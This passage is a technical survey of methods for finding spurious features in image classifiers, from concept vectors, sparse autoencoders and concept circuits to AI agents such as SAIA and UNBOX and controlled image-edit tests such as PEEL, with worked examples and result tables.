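The simplest way to get a concept vector is to compare images with and without the feature. Suppose a layer has only two units, and their average activations are (3, 1) for images with a tunnel and (1, 1) for images without one. The difference, (2, 0), is a concept vector for tunnels. To measure its influence, a tester calculates how fast the logit rises with each activation, multiplies each rate by the matching entry in the vector, and adds the results. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.0$, so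 adding the vector should raise the logit by about 1. Delzer and Bender point out that all the images should come from one class. Otherwise the vector mixes the feature with other differences between the classes.

This requires someone to have labelled the tunnels, so it can test a suspected feature but can't discover one. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations $z$ as a much longer list $f(z)$, in which most numbers are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original from it:

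$$f(z) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{T} z), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^{T} f(z), \qquad L = \|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \|f(z)\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss $L$ penalises reconstruction errors and, with a strength of $\lambda$, the total size of the numbers in the long list. The second penalty leaves only a few non-zero entries per image, so each recurring pattern tends to get its own entry. An entry's concept vector is its row in $W_{\text{dec}}$. To find out what an entry stands for, a tester looks at the images that make it largest.

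People find these entries easier to understand than single units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers rated a mix of examples of both without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field rated them too. Both groups judged the autoencoder's entries more interpretable in every layer. They found the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some entries there stood for things like the gap between two objects, which a tester looking for nameable features might well overlook.

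### Concepts borrowed from another model

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and used its entries to audit a collection of images. For each class, it sorts the concepts into three types. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, context concepts are all the others, and bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually common in the class. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, so the beach should be classed as a bias concept and the shell as a target concept.

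To separate shell from beach, ConceptScope masks parts of the image and uses CLIP to measure how well the result matches the class name. Suppose the match is 0.30 for the full image, 0.20 without the shell and 0.24 with only the shell. The shell's necessity is $0.30/0.20 = 1.5$ and its sufficiency is $0.24/0.30 = 0.8$, so its score is their average, 1.15. If the match is 0.28 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the beach scores 0.84. ConceptScope labels concepts that score well above the class's average as targets.

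Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with slice-discovery methods on NICO++. Their measure was again precision at 10, here the share of a method's ten top-ranked images that really contain the spurious feature:

| Method | 75% correlation | 90% correlation | 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| FACTS | 55.0% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| ViG-Bias | 60.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| ConceptScope | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74.0% |

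The comparison favours ConceptScope in one respect, because the other methods have to infer the feature from a classifier's errors, while ConceptScope looks for settings that are common in the training images and then finds test images that contain them. This makes it useful when there are no errors. However, ConceptScope never examines the classifier, so its results describe correlations in the data rather than the features the classifier depends on.

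Choi and Lim ran 34 ImageNet classifiers on groups of test images. Accuracy was highest when the target and bias concepts were both strong, and it fell when only the target was strong. We would expect this if the classifiers used the bias concepts, but turtles away from beaches, for example, may also be harder to see.

Another weakness is that ConceptScope uses CLIP to decide what is relevant. If CLIP recognises sea turtles partly by the beach, masking the beach will lower the match, and ConceptScope may label the beach as a target. It is therefore most likely to mislabel irrelevant features as targets when the tested classifier and CLIP both depend on them.

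*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gets its concepts directly as words. A VLM writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP then scores each description by how much better it matches its own image than the other images in the batch, and the VLM learns to prefer the higher-scoring ones. "A photograph of an animal" would score badly because it fits too many images. The researchers trained the VLM this way for ten rounds on nature photographs, then used it unchanged on 29,967 images of skin lesions.

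Some of these images contain coloured calibration patches, which appear with benign lesions. The researchers had not given the VLM any information about the patches, but its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". They then tested a classifier that used the images' similarity to such descriptions to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. When they inserted a patch into malignant images that it had classified correctly, it misclassified 74.9% of them. They then used the patch descriptions to select training images for removal, which removed 83.4% of the images with patches, and retrained the classifier. The error rate fell to 59.9%.

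The 74.9% is strong evidence of dependence, because changing the image changed the decision. The fall to 59.9% suggests that the descriptions had picked out the right images, but most of the problem remained. Discovery also wasn't completely automatic. The VLM produced the patch concepts unprompted, but the researchers used existing patch labels to decide which groups of concepts to filter on. Without those labels, a person would have had to notice the patches among the other descriptions. And since the classifier works on descriptions, the result is little evidence about features in an ordinary network that the VLM wouldn't mention.

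### Ranking concepts by how they would correct an error

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, extract concepts from the network being tested. Their method needs images with class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other features. For example, a network might be trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of the birds are on the matching background.

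The method first collects the images that the network labels "landbird", cuts them into patches and records the last layer's activations for each patch. It then approximates the table of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers, $A \approx UW^{T}$. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. Because the numbers can't be negative, the method can only reconstruct a patch's activations by adding concepts, which tends to produce recognisable parts. With ten concepts per class, one might stand for feathers and another for bamboo.

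To rank the concepts, the method uses the images that the network gets wrong. For each, it calculates how the activations would have to change to make the right answer more likely, and takes one step in that direction:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $L$ is the network's loss on the true label and $d$ is the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same. The method then checks which concepts the step switched on or off.

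Suppose the network mistakes 40 landbirds for waterbirds, mostly because the birds are over water. The bamboo concept is active in 4 of these images before the step and in 32 after it, a rise of 0.70 per image. The network also mistakes 50 waterbirds for landbirds. Bamboo is active in 45 of these images before the step and in 15 after it, a fall of 0.60 per image. The bias score is the average of the rise and the fall, 0.65. The concept for a landbird's body should change less in the first group, because the body was already in the picture. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept with a score above 0.55 as spurious.

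On Waterbirds, concepts above this threshold consistently showed background, and automatic labels for them included "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. The threshold also produces false alarms. The researchers trained some networks on coloured digits in which colour didn't predict the digit, so there was no colour bias to find. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the images used for the audit, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in networks trained on biased colours. None of the false alarms scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have removed them, at the risk of missing real cases.

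Like slice discovery, the method relies on errors, and Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when there are plenty of them.

### Strong influence but rare co-occurrence

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, flag suspicious features without using errors. They work with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them through a series of layers. For each layer, they train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it turns activations into a long list that is mostly zeros, but it learns to predict what part of each layer computes instead of reconstructing its own input. Its weights therefore describe how a concept in one layer affects concepts in later layers. The result is a concept circuit, a diagram of concepts with arrows between them.

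The strength of the arrow from concept $s$ to concept $t$ depends on how well the directions that $s$ adds to the activations match the direction that $t$ responds to:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle, \qquad \hat w_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active})\; w_{s \to t}$$

The sum covers the layers between the two concepts. The raw strength $w$ can be large for two concepts that rarely occur together, because thousands of directions share the same space. Chen, Li and Peng call this interference and reduce it by multiplying $w$ by how often both concepts are active. When they set the ten strongest concepts by this adjusted measure to their average values for each of 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Choosing the ten by raw strength lowered it only to 48%, and choosing them at random didn't lower it at all.

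To search for spurious features, they find the concept that most influences a class's logit. They then check how often each earlier concept is active together with it in images of the class, using images from three collections to reduce the effect of any one collection's quirks. A concept is suspicious if it has a strong influence but rarely occurs with the class. This rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Other researchers had already reported both as spurious features of ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that the rule can find real ones.

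However, the rule assumes that spurious features are rare in the combined images. DiDAE found that a classifier depended on railway tracks to recognise freight cars, and most photographs of freight cars probably include tracks in any collection. A concept for tracks would therefore be both influential and common, and Chen, Li and Peng call such concepts "causal". The rule could also flag an uncommon type of freight car as spurious, even though it is good evidence. Two example classes are too few to show how often either mistake happens.

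### Does the network use the features it contains?

A network can represent a feature without using it. Its activations might differ between red and blue cars even if the output weights don't use the difference. Chen, Li and Peng found concepts that were often active in images of a class but had little influence on the network's prediction of that class. So a clear concept vector or a striking set of example images doesn't prove that the network relies on a spurious feature.

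Ranking by influence answers part of this objection, and researchers can answer more of it by suppressing the concept and measuring how the network's decisions change. Vitry and colleagues subtract the flagged concepts from the activations and scale the result back to the original length. They then measure accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and feature on which the network is least accurate. If the flagged concepts were causing errors in that group, accuracy should rise. As a control, they suppress the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

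Chen, Li and Peng similarly compared the circuits for land and water backgrounds in a classifier built on CLIP, then suppressed every concept that appeared in only one circuit. This tests a known feature, because they had to know each training image's background.

| Accuracy on | No change | Chosen concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group (Vitry and colleagues) | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
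| CelebA hair colour, worst group (Vitry and colleagues) | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Waterbirds on land (Chen, Li and Peng) | 48% | 71% | 22% |

The two Waterbirds results are convincing because suppressing the chosen concepts helped where the background had been misleading, and random suppression didn't. The CelebA result is much weaker, because the figure for random suppression has an uncertainty of 17.9 points, about twice the gap between it and the figure for the chosen concepts.

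Suppression can also fail when the method flags the right concept. In the experiments with coloured digits, suppressing the flagged concepts didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered the worst group's accuracy, although random suppression did more harm. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape were so entangled in the activations that removing one damaged the other.

The work on the residual replacement model includes a more targeted test on seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features. The researchers traced the circuit for one image from each class and suppressed the single entry that stood for the spurious feature, such as graffiti for "freight car". They then measured how well the network's scores separated images of the real object from images that contained only the spurious feature. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was almost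 unchanged at 84.8%. So the network had been using these entries, and it could recognise the objects about as well without them.

Successfully suppressing a concept doesn't confirm that it was named correctly. In CelebA, the network has to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the known spurious feature. The flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender. Several showed hair, and one responded only to dark hair. Vitry and colleagues think the concepts for blond hair may capture its length or shape, which would be spurious, but they can't say what the dark-hair concept captures beyond colour. They may therefore have suppressed some of the hair colour information that the network was supposed to use.

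## AI agents that propose features and test them

When a tester finds that a network fails in tunnels, or that one of its units responds to water, a person still has to think of the next experiment. Researchers have begun to give this job to AI agents, meaning language models that can also look at images, run code and choose their next step. The agent looks at the images that a classifier scores highest, guesses which feature raises the score, tests the guess by generating or editing images, and revises it based on the new scores.

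MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (2024), first ran on a version of GPT-4 that could process images, and it stopped once it had reached an explanation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, which must check its explanation on new images before it can stop.

### One investigation by SAIA

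SAIA receives a model and a target concept, such as "vase". The model can be a classifier or an object detector, as long as it gives each image a score for the concept. SAIA doesn't need access to the model's internals. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and works by writing short Python programs that use six tools. It can:

- get the model's score for any image
- retrieve the highest-scoring photographs from a fixed collection
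- generate an image from a text description
- edit an existing image
- ask another AI model what a set of images has in common
- save images and results in a notebook

If nearly all the highest-scoring vases hold flowers, SAIA might list flowers, ceramic and indoor light as possible explanations. It could then generate images of vases with and without flowers, edit a ceramic vase to look like glass, and compare the scores. The model that describes the images isn't given these explanations, so its descriptions are less likely to favor them.

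When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it runs a self-check, in which a separate language model writes 20 image descriptions to test that conclusion. For example, if the conclusion is that a model scores vases higher when they hold flowers, ten descriptions are of vases with flowers and ten are of vases without. Everything else can vary within each set. An image generator produces the images, and the tested model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, it receives the images and scores, along with ten high-scoring photographs, and starts another round. In one run, SAIA concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. In the self-check, the highest scores went to bears with a child playing with them, which gave SAIA a narrower explanation to test.

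SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. The limit is ten, and if no explanation has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the model's scores. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### Detectors with a built-in dependence

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues needed models whose dependences they already knew. They assembled 130 of them from existing networks. For a bird detector that depends on beaches, the score for an image $x$ is

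$$M(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird somewhere else} \\ \text{a low random number} & \text{if there is no bird} \end{cases}$$

Here $O(x)$ is the score from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts the name of any object. A second network, SigLIP, judges whether the image shows a beach. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependence. If Grounding DINO gives a bird 0.80, the bird keeps that score on a beach. Elsewhere it gets 0.40 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and only 0.08 when $\alpha$ is 0.9. (Li and colleagues describe multiplying by $\alpha$ itself, but they also write that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependence, so $1-\alpha$ is probably what they used.)

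The benchmark covers 18 kinds of dependence, but many of them are similar. They consist of five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and whether a person in the image is male, female, young or old. Sixty of the models depend on gender or age. Half of these follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on women, and the other half reverse it.

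Li and colleagues rate an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. As in the self-check, they generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. Predictiveness is the fraction of the 20 that score as expected. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, the predictiveness is 16/20, or 0.80. Guessing would give about 0.50.

SAIA's descriptions became more predictive with more rounds, and came close to the correct description, which Li and colleagues used as a ceiling. SAIA did better than a method that only describes the highest-scoring images, and better than a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more attempts.

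The measure favours SAIA over the first two of these because SAIA can keep revising until it passes almost the same test. SAIA's advantage is more modest when explanations are compared by meaning. For models with $\alpha$ at 0.9, GPT-4 had to choose which of two explanations was closer to the true dependence, and it preferred SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on the rival method. Two equally good methods would each win 50%.

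The benchmark is also easier than a trained network in some ways. Every built-in dependence has a name, because SigLIP can only detect features that someone has described in words. Each model has one such feature, or two in a smaller experiment, and the feature acts like a switch. In a trained network, a dependence on beaches may be mixed up with sand, bright light and a low horizon. The benchmark can also penalise a correct finding. Grounding DINO was trained on photographs and probably has dependences of its own, but an agent that reported one would get no credit.

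### Two features at once

Li and colleagues built ten more models with two dependences each. In five of them, the score is high only if both features are present, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach. In the other five, either feature is enough. The table shows how many features each agent identified:

| Model's rule | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
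| | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA found both features in 80% of the models that need both and in 20% of those where either is enough. These rates are very uncertain because there were only five models of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 99% for the first rate and about 1% to 72% for the second.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the second kind because it stopped after finding one feature. That can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither feature in the other three. It concluded that the bench detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

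More generally, changing one feature at a time may have no effect on the score. Suppose the detector gives 0.80 to a wooden bench on a beach. The score stays at 0.80 if SAIA changes the wood to metal or moves the wooden bench to a city, because either the wood or the beach is enough to keep it high. It falls to 0.08 only if SAIA makes both changes. An agent that starts with this image and tests the features separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

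In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that trained classifiers can have a similar problem. Suppose the core feature adds 3 to the logit for the right answer, and two spurious features each add 2 when they point to that answer and subtract 2 when they point away from it. When all three features agree, the logit is 7. Reversing one spurious feature lowers it to 3, which doesn't change the decision, but reversing both lowers it to −1, which does. A search that stops when no single edit changes the decision would therefore stop too early. The tester can avoid this mistake here by recording the logit, which falls by 4 with each reversal. That wouldn't help with the bench detector, whose score doesn't change until both features do.

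*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tests each explanation of a language model's feature on 12 examples that should activate the feature and 12 matched examples that shouldn't. If two explanations have similar support, the agent reports both. An agent for images could likewise report both wood and beaches, since each would predict high scores for the bench detector.

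### Classrooms and crosswalks

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. According to Li and colleagues, nobody had documented these dependences before.

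They then collected real photographs with and without each feature, to see whether the findings held outside generated images. The average scores were:

| Model and concept | Feature | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
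| YOLOv8, biker | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but the one for teachers is only 0.02 in real photographs. CLIP's score measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "A picture of a teacher". Whether a difference of 0.02 changes a decision depends on how well the image matches the other candidate sentences, which this experiment didn't include.

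The pedestrian result matters more for safety. A score of 0.07 is so low that a detector would normally ignore the person, and people do cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But the photographs with and without crosswalks probably differ in other ways. People away from crosswalks may be further from the camera, partly hidden or in darker streets, which would make them harder to detect. The gap in the generated images was half as large as in the photographs, 0.21 compared with 0.42. The results give a tester good reason to suspect that crosswalks affect detection, and the next step would be to remove the crosswalk from a photograph without changing the pedestrian.

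### UNBOX: searching with only a probability

SAIA starts from photographs that the model scores highly. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that needs no photographs, or even the name of the class. It suits a commercial service that returns only probabilities. The tester picks one of the classifier's outputs, say number 801, and UNBOX looks for words that make an image generator draw pictures for which the classifier gives that output a high probability.

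UNBOX starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". The generator draws it and the classifier returns a probability. UNBOX compares this probability with a running average of the earlier ones, which shows whether the prompt is improving, and with a target, which shows how far it still has to go. A lookup table turns these numbers into advice in plain English. For example, if the probability is 0.004, the average is 0.002 and the target is 0.01, the advice is roughly that the prompt is on the right track but needs more changes. One language-model agent uses the advice to suggest specific changes, and a second rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

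UNBOX also records which words have worked. When a prompt scores well, UNBOX draws a separate image from each of its meaningful words and keeps the five words whose images get the highest probabilities. The search ends when the classifier has chosen the target class for ten images in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes up to about four hours per class.

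Carnemolla and colleagues first tested whether the five words identify the class, comparing them with the real names of 30 ImageNet classes. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a ResNet50 classifier and 0.49 for a vision transformer. The best of three rival methods, which all need the network's weights, scored 0.77 and 0.40. Random words scored 0.03, or one in 30, so these figures appear to be the share of classes matched to the right name. UNBOX scored lower, at 0.56 and 0.43, when its words had to match real photographs of the class, while the best rivals scored 0.85 and 0.63.

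UNBOX can often work out what a class is from probabilities alone. Finding spurious features is a different task, and most of the evidence that UNBOX can do it is a set of examples. ResNet50's "snorkel" output responded to water, waves and sea animals. The vision transformer's "library" output responded to classrooms, and its "space bar" output responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. Singla and Feizi had already found something similar for "space bar".

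These examples don't show how strong the dependences are. In this experiment, UNBOX counted a prompt as successful if it reached a probability of 0.01, which is ten times what an even split over 1,000 classes would give but usually far too low to change a decision. When the words don't match the class name, UNBOX may have correctly found a bias in the classifier, as Carnemolla and colleagues argue, or its search may have failed. The matching test can't distinguish between these explanations.

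UNBOX also tests a different requirement from SAIA. SAIA includes the target object in every test image of its self-check, so it tests requirements of the form "if there is a pedestrian, detect it". A high snorkel score for a picture of waves with no snorkel would violate the opposite requirement, that the classifier must not answer "snorkel" when there isn't one. It can't violate "if there is a snorkel, detect it", because that requirement applies only to images with a snorkel.

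For datasets with a known bias, Carnemolla and colleagues changed the procedure. For Waterbirds, they started from "a picture of a bird", had a VLM describe each generated image that the classifier confidently assigned to the target class, and counted the most common descriptions. These included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. They then used the descriptions to divide the training images into groups and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% achieved with the true group labels. The groups were evidently roughly right, although grouping and retraining require the training images, which UNBOX otherwise doesn't need.

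Counting descriptions has the same weakness as SEFAR's count of blue vehicles, since "branch" may be common only because image generators often draw birds on branches.

### Features that an agent doesn't think of

An agent tests only the features it proposes, and its instructions can influence what it proposes. SAIA's instructions list settings, demographic groups, technical properties such as lighting, and spurious associations as things to consider. They also give two example answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. White objects and beach settings are both among the benchmark's 18 kinds of dependence. The instructions don't reveal which feature any particular model depends on, but they do suggest kinds of features to test, so the benchmark results may overstate how well SAIA would find a kind that nobody had suggested.

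SAIA's explanations were less accurate for models that reverse a stereotype, such as the apron detector that prefers men, though they still improved from round to round. Li and colleagues think the language model's own biases probably caused the lower accuracy. They also found similar bias in the image generator, which almost always drew a man when SAIA prompted it for a person wearing a tie.

UNBOX works poorly on features that are hard to put into words. One example is the class "howler monkey", whose ImageNet photographs often have dense leaves in the background. Carnemolla and colleagues think the classifier depends on subtle textures and shapes there. Changing the words of a prompt barely affected the probability, which gave the search little guidance.

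A search depends less on what an agent already expects if it takes suggestions from the tested model's errors. Alavi's system, MD-PEEL, compares captions of images that a classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with captions of those it gets right most confidently. A language model turns the differences into features to test, and a filter then removes properties of the object itself, leaving only its context. This sensibly protects core features, but it would probably also remove the colour of the car ahead. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the tested model's responses to retrain the agent that proposes the tests. It looks for social biases in VLMs, but the same idea could help an agent move beyond its first guesses about a classifier.

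### Results with newer language models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an old model when Li and colleagues published their results in October 2025, and a newer model would probably suggest better features. But related work gives mixed evidence on how much agents gain from running their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on SAIA, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of language models. The agent used its tools about 14 times for each part, but its explanations matched those of human experts about as often as those the same model wrote after a single look at a fixed set of results.

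The study also found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published answer to at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial clues. In vision, similarly, an agent that reports water backgrounds for Waterbirds may have learned about them from the many papers on that dataset. SAIA's findings about aprons and gender could also partly be good guesses. The models that reverse a stereotype are a better test because the obvious guess about them is wrong.

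By September 2026, agents had improved but were still behind experts on a related task. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agent configurations sparse autoencoder tools and 20 tasks. The best agents came close to the expert baseline at finding entries that respond to a given concept but not to similar ones. They were much worse at using those entries to steer what a model generates, which is a more direct test of cause and effect.

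A tester also needs to know what an agent has tried. *Bench the Weights* (November 2026) asks agents to find faults in damaged networks and tells them to write a hypothesis at the top of every block of code. OpenAI's models did this almost every time, with GPT-6 Luna the lowest at 85%. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models did it about half the time, and Mistral Large 4 did it in 5 of 3,746 blocks. If an agent reports no dependence on colour and has left no such record, the tester can't easily tell whether it found no effect or never tested colour.

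## Testing whether the feature itself changes the decision

SAIA reported that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians better at crosswalks. To check this, a tester could take 1,000 photographs of pedestrians whom the detector finds at crosswalks, have an image editor paint over the crosswalks, and run the detector again. Suppose it now misses 160 of the pedestrians. The missing crosswalk may be the reason, but there are four other possible explanations, and each needs its own control:

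| What else could have happened | In this example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The edit damaged the core feature | The editor also painted over the pedestrian's legs | A validator, meaning a person or model that checks whether the pedestrian is still intact |
| The editor left artefacts | The new asphalt is blurry, and the detector reacts to the blur | A placebo edit, in which the same editor repaints the same area as a crosswalk |
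| Other features changed too | The editor also removed a traffic light or darkened the street | A difference check, which compares the two images outside the edited area |
| The result is luck | The tester tried 20 features and reports the one that passed | A correction for multiple tests |

If none of the 20 features matters and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A common remedy is Holm's correction, which uses each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature had no effect. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, though it can miss a real but weak dependence. The tester should then repeat the successful test on new images, because the best of 20 results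 usually looks stronger than it is.

The correction doesn't help with the other three problems. If the editor damages the pedestrian every time, the p-value will be tiny but the conclusion will still be wrong.

### How much can invalid edits explain?

Suppose the validator accepted all 1,000 edited photographs, but 100 of them are actually invalid because the pedestrian is damaged. These are false accepts. Write $c$ for the share of accepted edits that change the decision and $\delta$ for the share that are invalid. Then

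$$c = (1-\delta)\,v + \delta\,b$$

where $v$ is the rate at which valid edits change the decision and $b$ is the rate for invalid ones. The tester wants to know $v$. Here $c$ is 0.16 and $\delta$ is 0.10, but $b$ is unknown. If every invalid edit changed the decision, valid edits account for 60 of the 160 changes, and $v$ is 60/900, or 6.7%. If no invalid edit did, $v$ is 160/900, or 17.8%. The true rate lies somewhere between the two, so invalid edits can't be the whole explanation. (SEFAR's average failure and precondition rates give a range of 10.4% to 17.5%.)

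This conclusion depends on knowing $\delta$ fairly well. If the tester estimated it by checking 50 edits and finding 5 invalid, the true share could plausibly be almost 20%, and invalid edits could then explain all 160 changes. Checking the 160 images on which the decision changed is more useful. If 40 of those edits are invalid and 120 are valid, $v$ is 120/900, or 13.3%.

### PEEL compares each edit with null edits

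PEEL (for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn), a procedure that Alavi developed, combines several of these controls:

1. The tester proposes edits, such as replacing the background, and applies them to about 1,000 images. A validator rejects images that look damaged.
2. PEEL measures how far each edit moves the classifier's logits on average. It compares this with null edits that shouldn't matter, such as a mirror image or a slight change of colour. An edit passes if it moves the logits significantly more than the strongest null edit, after Holm's correction.
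3. An audit checks 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind. PEEL drops a kind of edit if more than 15% could plausibly be invalid. Even with no invalid edits among the 50, the plausible maximum is 5.8%.
4. PEEL retrains the classifier on edited images and repeats the search on the new classifier.

On Waterbirds, replacing the background moved the difference between the two logits by 5.3 to 5.6 on average, while no null edit moved it by more than 1.7. Alavi also deliberately included an invalid edit, which pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. This edit also passed the comparison with the null edits, as expected, since a classifier should respond to the bird. PEEL rejected it only at the audit. A large change in the logits is therefore evidence that a feature influences the decision, but it doesn't show whether the feature is irrelevant or core.

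### The placebo must use the same operation

MD-PEEL, the version that uses the classifier's errors to identify suspected features, showed that the choice of null edit matters a great deal. It removes a suspected feature from the images the classifier is most confident about and adds it to images the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. The first null edits were a small change in brightness and a slight blur.

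Those were too weak. An image with an extremely high score probably owes some of it to details of its particular background, so almost any large edit will lower the score. When Alavi replaced backgrounds in the Waterbirds images with others of the same type, such as one land scene with another, the most confident scores fell by 1.6 to 2.3 on average. Changing land to water or water to land lowered them by about 9. A proper placebo therefore has to perform the same operation as the real edit without changing the suspected feature. Alavi reran the tests with such placebos added:

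| Edits that passed the test | Brightness and blur only | Same-operation placebo added |
|---|---|---|
| Placebos tested as if they were real edits | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Features that retraining had already dealt with | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Suspected features in the first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

With the weak null edits, more than a fifth of the placebos passed, even after Holm's correction. The stricter test removed these false alarms and kept every first-round finding. However, Alavi chose the stricter test after seeing the first results, and the dependences in these datasets are strong. A weaker dependence might not have passed.

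Passing the test also doesn't confirm that the feature is named correctly. In one run, MD-PEEL's candidate features included "a seaside setting", "vegetation" and "bamboo". It tested them all with the same edit, which replaced the whole background, so they all got the same result. That result is good evidence that the classifier uses the background, but bamboo itself may not affect its decisions.

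### Generated edits compared with exact ones

For some datasets, Alavi could make exact edits because the images consist of separate layers, such as a bird cut out and pasted onto a background. For others, and for comparison, an image generator had to make the edits. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group after retraining. UrbanCars asks whether a car is a city or a country type, and the two Spawrious datasets ask for a dog's breed:

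| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks added | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.8% | not possible | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | not possible | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | not possible | 46.5% |

Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets but were much less effective than exact ones wherever Alavi could compare them. Damage to the birds or cars wasn't the main reason for this gap. In early trials, the editing model InstructPix2Pix redrew the object in 75% to 81% of images, and the validator, a VLM, accepted many of these edits. On Waterbirds, 64% of accepted edits had altered the bird. Alavi then let the generator paint only outside the object, or pasted the original object back afterwards,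 and the damage almost disappeared.

The remaining problem was that many edits didn't change the feature. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, according to a separate detector. Some edits weren't meant to change it, so the actual success rate may be a little higher. None of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark.

An editor that often fails to remove the suspected feature can hide a real dependence. Suppose it removes only 30% of the crosswalks, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 20% of those images and none of the others. The tester will measure a miss rate of just 6% across all the images. A faulty placebo can also hide a dependence. Alavi's generated placebos were supposed to preserve the background type but changed it in up to 23% of images, which makes the real edit look weaker by comparison. A validator should therefore check that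 the core feature is unchanged and that the suspected feature has changed.

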